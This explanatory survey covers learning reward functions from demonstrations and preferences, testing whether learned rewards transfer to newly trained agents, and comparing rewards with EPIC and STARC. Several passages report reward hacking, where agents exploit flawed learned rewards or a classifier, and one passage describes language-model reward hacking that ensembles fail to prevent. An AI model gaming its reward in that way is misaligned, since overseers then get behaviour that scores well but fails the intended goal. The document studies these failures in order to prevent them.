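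In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) labelled each demonstration as better than random behaviour. They found that this worked better than comparing it with the behaviour of half-trained agents. This is probably because an expert almost always does better than random behaviour, even in a short clip, so fewer labels are false.

Their main aim was to compare six types of simulated feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, ratings from 1 to 10, corrections of the agent's behaviour, scores for typical combinations of state and action, and comparisons between such combinations. They trained a similar six-layer network on each type, using an ordinary regression loss for ratings and scores and treating the other four types as comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.

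With error-free feedback, agents trained with some of the networks matched the expert in three of the ten environments. In others, such as Ant and Swimmer, agents did significantly worse than with the true reward. Scores and comparisons of typical states generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best in Swimmer. These results show that one architecture can handle very different feedback, but not which type saves the most effort, because each network received about 10,000 items of its own type, and 10,000 demonstrations would take a person far more effort than 10,000 comparisons. To combine the types, Metz and colleagues put the separate networks into an ensemble, so the types shared no weights.

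Learning from ranked demonstrations doesn't require assuming that the expert is good. In T-REX, which Daniel Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, the demonstrations are ranked from worst to best. T-REX cuts clips from two demonstrations and labels the clip from the higher-ranked one as better. Ten ranked demonstrations give 45 pairs, and each pair can supply many pairs of clips. The reward network can learn from these labels what separates good play from bad, and may then give an even higher score to play that no demonstrator achieved. Some labels will be wrong, because a clip from a good demonstration can still be worse than a clip from a bad one.

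*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) also points out that T-REX learns how the demonstrations compare with each other, but not how they compare with other behaviour. If the cup stays level in every demonstration, nothing in the ranking shows that tipping it is bad.

### Training on both losses together

An engineer can also keep a single network and train it on the sum of the two losses:

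loss = comparison loss + λ × demonstration loss

Training one reward network on both losses together avoids transferring or resetting weights, but it requires choosing λ, the relative weight of the losses. The losses may also conflict. AILP, a 2022 method by Taranovic and colleagues, adds a preference loss to adversarial imitation. As the policy approaches the expert, a GAIL-style discriminator scores their behavior more similarly, while the preference loss still trains the network to score a spill lower than a level cup. The two losses therefore conflict more as the policy improves.

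LEOPARD, the method of Brown and colleagues, avoids this by turning both kinds of feedback into rankings. For each item i that ranks above something else, the loss uses the probability

P(i) = exp βR(i) / (exp βR(i) + Σ exp βR(k))

where the sum covers only the items ranked below i. In a comparison there is one such item, and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. A demonstration ranks above all the agent's runs so far and above any worse demonstrations. Failed demonstrations can go at the bottom, below the agent's runs.

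Giving each demonstration its own term in the loss keeps a high-scoring demonstration from masking a low-scoring one. Suppose the network scores two demonstrations 10 and 0, and scores a run by the agent 5. A simpler loss might use only the probability that the best choice is one of the demonstrations. That probability is 99.3%, so the loss is just 0.007, even though the agent's run outranks the second demonstration. In LEOPARD, the second demonstration's own term is exp 0 / (exp 0 + exp 5) = 0.7%, which adds 5.0 to the loss. Brown and colleagues show that the simpler loss also raises the score fastest for whichever demonstration already scores highest, so a random preference at the start of training tends to reinforce itself.

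The ranking loss is easier to use than the usual maximum-entropy loss because it can't fall below zero. With a fixed set of runs by the agent, the maximum-entropy loss can improve indefinitely as the gap between the expert's scores and the agent's widens, so engineers have to fix the amount of training in advance. LEOPARD instead trains until the loss has roughly stopped changing. Each data source counts in proportion to its size, so a single demonstration doesn't outweigh 1,000 comparisons. An extra term penalises jumps in reward from one step to the next.

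Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD with simulated feedback on four tasks with fixed-length episodes. Runs that used both comparisons and demonstrations received half as many of each as runs that used only one. The scores are averages of the true reward over 16 runs, and those for methods other than LEOPARD come from the best of several settings. "Deep IRL" is maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network.

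| | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, half of each | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| AILP, half of each | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| Deep IRL, demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| Deep IRL, then comparisons, half of each | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

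LEOPARD's average was higher in all four tasks when it trained on half demonstrations and half comparisons than when it trained on comparisons alone. Compared with demonstrations alone, the mix raised the average in two tasks and lowered it in two, and all four differences are small enough to be due to chance. Mixing the two was therefore a safe choice for someone who didn't know which would work better.

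LEOPARD's large lead over the other methods is harder to interpret. It received the order of the demonstrations, which the other methods couldn't use. It also beat deep IRL by a wide margin in Half Cheetah and Ant when both had only demonstrations, so part of its lead doesn't come from combining feedback. Brown and colleagues also wrote their own version of AILP, which left out its special exploration phase and its method for choosing comparisons.

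LEOPARD also assumes that a good demonstration is better than anything the agent will ever do. This was reasonable here because the demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward. In a game like Enduro, where agents soon outperform the expert, the loss would penalize them for improving.

### Using demonstrations to weight the steps in a clip

A comparison doesn't show which step made one clip better. Search-based preference weighting (SPW), which Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, uses demonstrations to guess. For each step in a clip, the software finds the most similar step in the demonstrations and measures the distance d between them. The step's weight is

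w = exp(−d/τ) / Σ exp(−d′/τ)

where the sum runs over all the steps in the clip and τ controls how unequal the weights are. The Bradley–Terry model then uses the weighted sum of rewards instead of the plain sum. With τ = 0.7, the best setting in their tests, steps at distances of 0.2, 1 and 2 get weights of 72%, 23% and 5%. The demonstrations never train the network directly, so there is no second loss to balance.

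Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, with stored data and a single demonstration. All the methods below used the same comparisons and the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Averaging over the eight tasks gives these success rates:

| Method | 100 comparisons | 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 45.2% | 42.5% |
| Adding automatic labels that favour the expert | 47.2% | 44.9% |
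| Training the policy to imitate first | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Pretraining the reward network on the demonstration | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| SPW | 62.1% | 68.7% |

In every task, SPW with 100 comparisons did better on average than comparisons alone with 200. One demonstration therefore helped more than 100 extra comparisons, although the extra comparisons did not improve the comparison-only method on average. In the two tasks where Gao and colleagues tried SPW with 200 answers from real people, it succeeded 56% and 70% of the time, compared with 2% and 40% for the automatic labels.

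Gao and colleagues also tried using the same weights in an extra loss term, which pulled each step's reward towards its weighted share of the clip's total. In a sweeping task with 200 comparisons, that version succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 75% for SPW. They suggest that the extra loss conflicts with the comparison loss.

SPW has a weakness that these tasks may hide. It gives the most weight to steps that resemble the expert's, but a person may reject a clip because of a step that doesn't. If the coffee arm spills at the third step in the example above, the spill gets only 5% of the weight, and the careful steps before it get most of the blame. SPW seems better suited to tasks where success depends on reaching a few key states than to tasks where avoiding mistakes matters most.

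### Training on one kind of data and continuing on the other

A common approach is to train the reward network on demonstrations first, since nobody has to answer questions during that stage, and then refine it with comparisons. An engineer saves the network after IRL, loads all its weights into the preference code and continues training. The optimiser's running averages are reset, and the policy's value estimates should be too, because they predict returns under the old reward. The network's output may also need rescaling.

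Brown and colleagues cite two robotics papers, by Palan and colleagues (2019) and Bıyık and colleagues (2022), as examples of this sequence. The method of Bıyık and colleagues is Bayesian: the demonstrations produce a *prior*, a probability for each candidate reward, and the comparisons update it. Suppose the demonstrations make it 80% likely that the person wants the cup kept away from the laptop. The person then chooses a clip that someone with this wish would choose 90% of the time, and someone without it 50% of the time. The probability rises to

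0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 88%

The order of the evidence makes no difference, because Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities together. Earlier evidence still counts, and enough comparisons can correct a mistaken prior as long as that prior didn't rule out the true reward.

An ordinary neural network has neither guarantee. Its weights represent a single reward and don't record how strongly the demonstrations support it. The demonstrations also drop out of the loss once the comparison stage begins. Brown and colleagues warn that the network may lose information that only the demonstrations could provide. Gao and colleagues worry instead that the network will overfit to the expert's behaviour and never recover.

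In tests by Brown and colleagues, deep IRL followed by training on comparisons scored lower in all four tasks than deep IRL alone with twice as many demonstrations. In three of the four, it also scored lower than LEOPARD trained only on comparisons, with twice as many of them. But these runs used different data, and no run trained on the same comparisons from random weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the IRL weights helped or hurt.

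Gao and colleagues did run that control. They trained two networks on comparisons in the same way, one starting from random weights and the other pretrained on a reward based on how close each step was to the demonstration. The pretrained network led to a lower average success rate in seven of the eight tasks, with 100 comparisons and again with 200, although several of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs.

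The most striking case is the sweeping task with 100 comparisons. The closeness reward alone succeeded 54% of the time and comparisons alone 40%, but pretraining on the closeness reward and then training on comparisons succeeded 0% of the time in all five runs. Gao and colleagues don't explain this particular failure. Perhaps the comparisons distorted the pretrained reward without replacing it, leaving a mixture that was worse than either. Given this result, engineers can't assume that a network trained in two stages will be at least as good as one trained only with the better stage.

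That pretraining wasn't IRL, however, because the target reward came from a distance formula. A controlled test of weight transfer would train a network by IRL, load it into a preference learner, and compare it with a randomly initialised network of the same design trained on the same preference data. The reverse test would start IRL from weights learned from preferences. None of the experiments described here includes either test.

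Freezing the first network, as *Residual Reward Models* does, keeps it from forgetting what it learned, but the second network must then learn to cancel the first one's errors.

### Learning the meanings first and the priorities second

Comparisons can also come first. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want to learn how much different people care about values such as efficiency and sustainability. They divide the work between the two kinds of feedback:

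1. For each value, experts compare behaviours on that value alone, for example by saying which of two routes is more sustainable. A reward network learns each value from these comparisons.
2. IRL then observes how one person behaves and finds the weights on those rewards that best explain it.

The first step uses comparisons because they leave less of the reward undetermined than demonstrations do. Once the value rewards are known, IRL has far less to learn. With two values, it only has to learn one weight, because the two weights add up to 1.

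In their example, a traveller can drive through the city centre or take the motorway. The centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Let w be the weight on efficiency. A traveller who takes the motorway reveals that

−2.1w − 1.2(1 − w) > −1.8w − 2.0(1 − w)

which means that w is below about 0.73. One observed choice has ruled out more than a quarter of the possible weights. To learn about another traveller, IRL needs new observations of that traveller's behaviour, but the experts don't have to repeat their comparisons.

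This arrangement avoids the forgetting problem because the second step only has to find the weights, not the meanings of the values. But it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value, that nobody wants less of any value, and that a person's overall reward is a weighted sum of the values. If people care about something that isn't on the list, such as avoiding tolls, IRL will fit their behaviour by assigning the wrong weights to efficiency and sustainability.

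### Sharing only an encoder

In a reward network for images, the early layers, called the *encoder*, pick out objects and positions, and the last layers turn these into a number. An engineer could keep an encoder that has learned to recognise a cup, reset the last layers, and train them on a different kind of feedback. This would remove a mistaken reward in the last layers but keep the ability to find the cup.

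Ibarz and colleagues tried several versions of this idea, with little success. Their policy and reward network both had to learn to interpret the Atari screen from scratch, so they tried sharing layers between the two to avoid duplicating that learning. This made training unstable, as did copying the policy's weights into the reward network. Sharing may cause instability because every update to the policy also changes the reward, even without new feedback. Layers pretrained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, made slightly better use of the feedback in a few games. Training on unlabelled frames from the games brought little improvement and more instability.

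None of these experiments shared an encoder between an IRL network and a preference network. That might work better than sharing a policy's encoder, since both networks have to represent what matters to a person. A policy's encoder also has to represent how actions change the world, information that DARL is designed to keep out of a reward that has to transfer.

Uchibe and Doya (2020), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, shared a different part, the value network. Their method, ERIL, learns from demonstrations with a discriminator that is much like AIRL's and contains a reward r(s) and the shaping term γV(s′) − V(s). AIRL's shaping network h often duplicates the value network that the reinforcement learning algorithm trains, so ERIL uses one network, V, for both. In each round, the discriminator loss updates V and the reward, and then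 the reinforcement learning step updates V again with the reward fixed.

On six simulated robots, ERIL needed fewer interactions with the environment than the five methods Uchibe and Doya compared it with, including behavioural cloning and GAIL. AIRL was not among the five, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sharing V. Uchibe and Doya also report that the entropy terms in their reward were critical to the method's efficiency.

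ERIL reduces how much the robot has to practice, which is different from reducing the number of demonstrations or comparisons needed. Its shared network, V, is also the part least suited to a new procedure, because it depends on the dynamics, like AIRL's h, and goes out of date when comparisons change the reward. An engineer who wanted to continue with preference learning would keep r and train a new V.

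## Does a learned reward still work when a new agent is trained on it?

A learned reward often doesn't work when a new agent is trained on it. In several experiments, one agent learned well alongside a reward network, but a new agent trained on the frozen network did badly under the true reward. The first agent's success is weak evidence that the network will work for a new agent, because training corrected the network mainly on the behaviour that the first agent produced.

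Suppose the coffee arm starts out spilling everywhere. The network learns from comparisons to give spills low reward, the arm stops spilling, and nearly all the new clips show level cups. The network's output for a wildly swinging cup then has less and less effect on the loss. If that output drifts, the arm is unaffected because it no longer swings the cup. But a new agent trained on this reward starts with random movements, so it swings the cup immediately and learns from whatever the network outputs there.

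The sampler's task was also easier. It learned from a long series of networks, each of which only had to reward the next improvement, while the relearner has to go from random movement to a tidy delivery using only the last network in the series.

None of this matters to an engineer who only needs an agent for the original environment, since they can keep the sampler and discard the reward network. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method is at most a way to learn a policy from preferences, with the reward function as a training aid.

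### The relearning test

To test whether a learned reward can be reused, researchers freeze the reward network, train a randomly initialised policy on its output, and measure that policy's return under the true reward. They usually do this in a simulator, where the true reward is known.

A new agent may score badly because of the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than the learned reward. To check, researchers can use the learned reward to score both the new agent and a policy they know is good. If the new agent gets the higher total, the reward is wrong. If the good policy does, the algorithm failed to find behaviour that the reward favours. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made this check on Half Cheetah in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their new agent, trained on a reward learned from 52,326 comparisons, had a true return of 1,237,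 against 3,447 for an agent trained on the true reward. The learned reward also scored the better agent higher, by 816 to 191, so they attributed the new agent's low return to the algorithm.

An agent trained on a learned reward can also score well when that reward is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and scores well, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

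### More practice for the sampler, worse relearners

McKinney and colleagues ran the relearning test on Half Cheetah. In each run of reward learning, a program answered 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, spread over 50 rounds. The sampler trained between rounds, and the researchers varied its total training from 1 million to 8 million steps (20,000 to 160,000 per round). They did ten runs for each setting and trained five relearners on each resulting reward.

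With the number of comparisons held fixed, more training improved the samplers, the agents trained while the reward was being learned, but worsened the relearners, the new agents trained on the finished reward. Choosing a setting by sampler performance alone would therefore have selected the worst one for training new agents.

The researchers think the clips are the cause. In a run with 8 million steps, most clips showed good running, while in a run with 1 million they covered the whole range from bad to good. A sampler that improves a lot between rounds leaves few clips of its intermediate stages, so the network may overfit to good running and guide an untrained agent badly. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't add clips of poor running to the larger-budget data to see if the relearners recovered.

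The effect also did not appear in a 10 × 10 grid with a reward in one corner, where relearners did slightly better than their samplers however long the samplers practised. The researchers suggest that in such a small world a sampler either finds the best policy in every round or fails completely, so there can be no gradual decline. Half Cheetah is also simple, because its true reward is almost a linear function of the network's inputs, and they warn that failures in harder tasks may have other causes.

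### Two rooms and five networks

Their clearest example is a 20 × 20 grid divided into an inside and an outside room by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The agent earns reward for staying inside. Samplers soon stay inside, so few comparisons involve the outside room. The researchers calculated each relearner's policy directly from the frozen reward, so a poor result couldn't come from a failure to explore.

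With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With a five-member ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The ensemble hardly changed the samplers' performance, so its benefit showed up only in the relearning test.

McKinney and colleagues attribute this to what they call reward delusions. The network has to output a reward for every outside cell, and a few of these happen to be very high. An optimal policy heads for the cell with the highest reward, so a single wrongly high reward can ruin it.

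If the errors in 200 outside cells are independent and have a standard deviation of 4, the largest will typically be about 11, which exceeds the best true reward in the grid, +10. Averaging five independent networks cuts the standard deviation to 4/√5 ≈ 1.8 and the largest error to about 4.9, so the agent stays inside. In a real network, neighbouring cells have similar errors, but the relearner's behaviour still depends on the largest error it can reach, and averaging still reduces that error.

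The ensemble result comes only from this kind of small grid. The Half Cheetah experiments all used single networks.

### Frozen rewards in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues had already run a similar test in their nine Atari games. They took the reward network from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained an agent from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the network was still changing, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, its reward according to the network rose dramatically while its game score collapsed.

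Another of their checks did not reveal this. They plotted the learned reward against the true reward over stretches of play by trained agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, the two matched reasonably well when the network had learned from a program's answers. But the plots covered only what a trained agent already did, which is the behaviour best covered by the network's training data.

The three failures occurred in the games where exploration is hard and useful comparisons are scarce. The experiment used only one frozen network per game, which is too few to estimate how often such failures happen.

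### Relearning from demonstrations

Rewards from adversarial IRL seem even less reliable. Gleave and colleagues trained rewards in the AIRL paper's maze, then trained new agents on them, both in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives average true returns (higher is better). Each result for new agents comes from nine training runs.

| Reward | Sampler | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
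|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL samplers did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The new agents failed even in the original maze, so changed dynamics can't fully explain the failure. The state-only reward had succeeded in the original paper, which suggests the outcome depends heavily on implementation.

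A likely cause is the forgetting that DARL's ensemble is meant to counter. To test this, Luo and colleagues ran GAIL on Half Cheetah and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They then trained a separate agent on the true reward and used each saved discriminator to score its behaviour from every stage of training. The early discriminators were good at identifying poor running, but the final ones gave it a higher reward than good running. A new agent trained on one of these final discriminators would get the wrong signal from the start.

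Preference learning is partly protected against this kind of forgetting because old comparisons normally stay in the dataset. A standard adversarial method trains only on the current policy's behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested a version of GAIL that keeps training on all of the policy's past behaviour. In their altered-gravity tests, this raised GAIL's reward consistency (how often the learned and true rewards agree about a policy update) by 39 percentage points on Ant, 14 on Walker and 5 on Hopper, but lowered it by 30 on Half Cheetah. DARL's averaged discriminators still did better on all four robots, though DARL also hides the dynamics from the reward.

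Other IRL methods have done better in relearning tests. McKinney and colleagues cite f-IRL, a 2020 method for which new agents trained on its learned rewards matched the expert. They also cite random expert distillation, which uses only the demonstrations to estimate how often an expert would visit each state. It needs no sampler, so the reward can't depend on the path a sampler took, but its estimates could be wrong far from the demonstrations.

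### Causal confusion

Broad data doesn't guarantee a usable reward either. Tien and colleagues used no sampler in their main experiments. They recorded 324 runs by an expert policy with varying amounts of random noise, from none to completely random, and a program ranked every pair. They then trained a reward network on these comparisons and a new agent on that network.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
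|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing agent a higher total than the good agent, so the reward was at fault.

In nearly all the feeding robot's recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further forward also brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward moving the spoon further forward, and the new agent moved it past the mouth and behind the person's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because high speed happened to go with high reward in the recordings. Researchers call it *causal confusion* when a network relies on something that accompanies success instead of what causes it.

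Removing irrelevant inputs helped the reaching robot a lot, and its performance improved almost steadily as more were removed. It didn't help with feeding, because the true reward uses the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

When the reward network had no input for the food's location, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought an empty spoon to the mouth. An agent trained on the true reward without that input still succeeded 99% of the time. A reward network may therefore need information that the policy can do without, so restricting its inputs to make it transferable is risky.

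A new agent can also fail when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin, even though the game rewards only the coin. Addressing this problem would mean changing the new agent's training environment rather than the reward network.

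### Do the remedies work?

The evidence is mixed for the most obvious remedy, wider data coverage. The Half Cheetah results of McKinney and colleagues are consistent with it, and keeping old behaviour helped GAIL on three robots out of four. But the recordings of Tien and colleagues ranged from expert to random and still left out the one mistake that mattered. More of the same data helped in feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In scratching, success never rose above about 1%. Random noise produces many clumsy versions of the expert's approach but rarely a deliberate movement behind someone's head.

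Ensembles help to the extent that their members make different mistakes. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n members has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging five ensemble members with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error by 55%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 23%, and adding more members can't bring it above 29%.

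The best evidence on shared errors comes from language models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one, the members had different random seeds in pretraining, the initial training on general text. In the other, the seeds differed only in the later fine-tuning on preferences. The ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better, and both kinds beat a single reward model. Neither eliminated reward hacking, because in some cases every member made a similar error. McKinney's five networks learned separately from random weights, so the grid result may be too optimistic for networks that share a pretrained base.

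*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit when several language models judge answers to school maths problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement between the judges gives no warning in such cases because it reveals only the errors they don't share.

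Shared errors are harder to avoid in ensembles that save compute by sharing a network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which several small output layers sit on one shared network. It also cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights spread through the network, resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers did. This fits the formula because adapters let the ensemble members differ more.

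Pessimistic scoring, which subtracts a multiple of the members' standard deviation, should lower the scores of the outside cells in the two-room grid even more, because the networks disagree there. It can't help if all five networks reward a spoon behind the head. It might also hurt relearning, because every new agent has to pass through unfamiliar states before it reaches familiar ones. McKinney and colleagues used only the average, so their results don't show whether pessimism is worth this risk.

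Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, isn't enough by itself. Ibarz and colleagues added noise to the network's inputs, penalised large outputs and adjusted the strength of regularisation during training, but their frozen rewards still failed in three games. Tien and colleagues tried constraining the policy instead, by training a classifier to recognise behaviour unlike the reward network's training data and penalising the agent for such behaviour. Performance got worse because the agent learned to exploit the classifier as well. They still think a different penalty might work.

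Continued human feedback has the best record of preventing reward hacking. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward was frozen. If an agent finds a loophole while people are still comparing clips, they soon see it and can mark it down. This protects the agent being trained at the time, but not necessarily the next one. The samplers in the Half Cheetah experiments had feedback throughout, and their rewards still failed when used to train a new agent. An engineer who relies on continued feedback therefore needs to collect new comparisons for each new agent, so reusing the reward network saves less work.

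### Comparing rewards without training an agent

A relearning test is slow, and its result holds only for the algorithm and environment tested. Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one would be more convenient, but simply subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because rewards that differ greatly in scale or potential shaping can still favour the same policies.

EPIC, the method of Gleave and colleagues, removes both differences before comparing. It first replaces each reward R with

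C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The small letters stand for the transition being scored. The capitals are states and actions drawn at random, and E averages over them. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, it lowers the reward for every transition out of s by 1, so R(s, a, s′) falls by 1, −R(s, A, S′) rises by 1, and the two changes cancel. The γR(s′, A, S′) term cancels the effect of the potential of s′, and the last term removes any constant.

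In the earlier corridor example with γ = 1, the potential was 5 at L and 0 at the other three states, so shaping alone gave the step S → L a reward of 5. If the next state is uniformly random, a step from L has an average reward of 1.25 − 5 = −3.75, and a step from S has an average reward of 1.25. The last term is zero, so the corrected reward is 5 − 3.75 − 1.25 = 0.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

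distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

In the maze experiment, the distances correctly predicted which rewards would work for training new agents. With transitions from a random policy, the distance from the true reward was 0.07 for the reward learned from comparisons, 0.57 for AIRL's state-only reward and 0.78 for its state-action reward. But the distance can depend heavily on the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true one except near a single state behind the wall, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Agents trained on Mirage failed completely, yet its distance was only 0.02 with transitions from a random policy and below 0.001 with an expert's, because neither policy often visited that area. With transitions from a mixture of the two policies, it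 was 0.40.

The same thing happens by accident in ordinary reward networks. Tien and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller network on the kind of data used for the feeding and reaching tasks. On transitions from the reward's training data, the larger network was closer to the true reward, with a distance of 0.21 against 0.23 for the smaller one. On transitions that agents visited while training on the rewards, the larger network was further away, at 0.71 against 0.60. So the transitions that matter most may be unknown until somebody trains an agent, which is the step EPIC was meant to avoid.

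EPIC also guarantees that the true return lost by optimising the learned reward is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the distance, where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents what the optimal policies do. This bound is loose in practice. If every true reward is +1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound improves on that limit only when K times the distance is below 1/8. The reward learned from comparisons in the maze has a distance of 0.07, so even a K of 2 would be too high for the bound to be useful.

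### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that this guarantee measures loss relative to ‖R‖, the size of the reward. A reward can include large values that the choice of policy doesn't affect, so a loss that is small relative to ‖R‖ may be most of what a good policy could gain. Their STARC distances measure loss relative to the gap in return between the best and worst policies.

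One version picks any fixed policy, such as a random one, and replaces the reward with

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where V is the fixed policy's expected return under R and S′ comes from the environment's real dynamics. This is how much better action a is than what the fixed policy does on average. Shaping drops out because raising a state's potential by 1 lowers V there by 1. The method then rescales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them.

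A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance guarantees a large loss for some policies. EPIC provides neither guarantee under this definition of loss.

EPIC and STARC give different results for a network that has learned "left at S is worth 5". EPIC counts the 5 as an error because the network outputs it wherever the agent ends up. STARC gives a distance of zero when calculated with the corridor open, because the mistake doesn't change the ranking of policies there, but a positive distance when calculated with the corridor blocked. An engineer who wants to use STARC for a transfer should therefore calculate it with the new environment's dynamics.

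Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random worlds with 32 states. The correlation between distance and the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD (a 2022 variant of EPIC that accounts for the dynamics), and 0.86 for STARC, or 0.87 with a different measure of size. These correlations are strong, but the test used random rewards, not neural networks with the systematic errors that the feeding robot exploited.

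Estimates are also noisy in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, STARC should have given a distance of 0 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward's negative. The order is right, so the method can rank candidates, but the distances can't be used as a threshold for accepting one. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that calculating EPIC exactly requires every possible transition, so it too must be approximated outside small environments.

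Outside benchmarks, nobody has the true reward to compare a learned reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting those that agree. A team with both demonstrations and comparisons could train a separate network on each and measure the distance between them. A large distance would show that at least one network is wrong, while a small one would be encouraging, though both networks might share a mistake if the demonstrations and clips only showed approaches to the mouth from the front.

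### Testing a network before reusing it

For someone about to train a new agent on an existing network, the evidence suggests running the cheap tests first:

1. Freeze the weights and the normalisation statistics, and write down what will change: the algorithm, the robot, the environment or all of them.
2. Test the network on comparisons it hasn't seen, including clips of beginners and half-trained agents. Low accuracy is a reason to stop, but 97% accuracy is no reason to trust it.
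3. Change one input at a time and watch the output. Moving the spoon past the mouth should lower the reward, and spinning the arm faster shouldn't raise it.
4. Compare the network with one trained on other feedback or from other initial weights, using EPIC or STARC on transitions from random, half-trained and expert policies.
5. Train several new agents in the original environment. Have people judge clips throughout, and stop if the learned reward keeps rising while the judgments get worse.
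6. If an agent does badly, score a known good policy with the network. If the good policy scores higher, fix the reinforcement learning algorithm. Otherwise, fix the reward.
7. Repeat the training in the changed environment, since success in the old one says little about it.
8. Add comparisons of any failures, retrain the network, and test it on another new agent. The agent whose mistakes supplied the corrections is now a sampler too, so its improvement doesn't count as a relearning test.

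## How are language-model rewards learned from demonstrations as well as preferences?

A language model's reward network can learn from demonstrations with almost the same loss it uses for preferences. The expert's response replaces the preferred answer, and a response the language model has just generated replaces the rejected one. Rewards learned this way have improved models more than copying the expert did, most clearly in school maths. Reusing such a reward with a different language model seems to work for picking the best of several answers, but is riskier for reinforcement learning.

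### A transformer with a single output

A language model processes and generates text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a vector that summarises the text so far, and a final layer turns this vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 of them in Llama 3). Engineers usually make a reward model by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that has a single output. The new layer has only a few thousand weights, and the rest of the weights come from pretraining. A reward model has therefore learned far more before reward training begins than the reward networks for simulated robots, which mostly start from random weights.

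The engineer can read the output once, at the last token, where the vector can reflect the whole response. This gives a score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x, which suits preference data because people compare whole responses. Alternatively, the engineer can read the output at every token and add up or average the scores.

A single score per answer can't represent every set of preferences. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example with three people and three answers. Each person has a consistent ranking, but two of the three prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. The best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair.

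### What changes from control tasks

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, describe text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token. These transitions are deterministic, so the simple maximum-entropy formula for p(τ), which can fail badly when transitions are random, is safe to use here.

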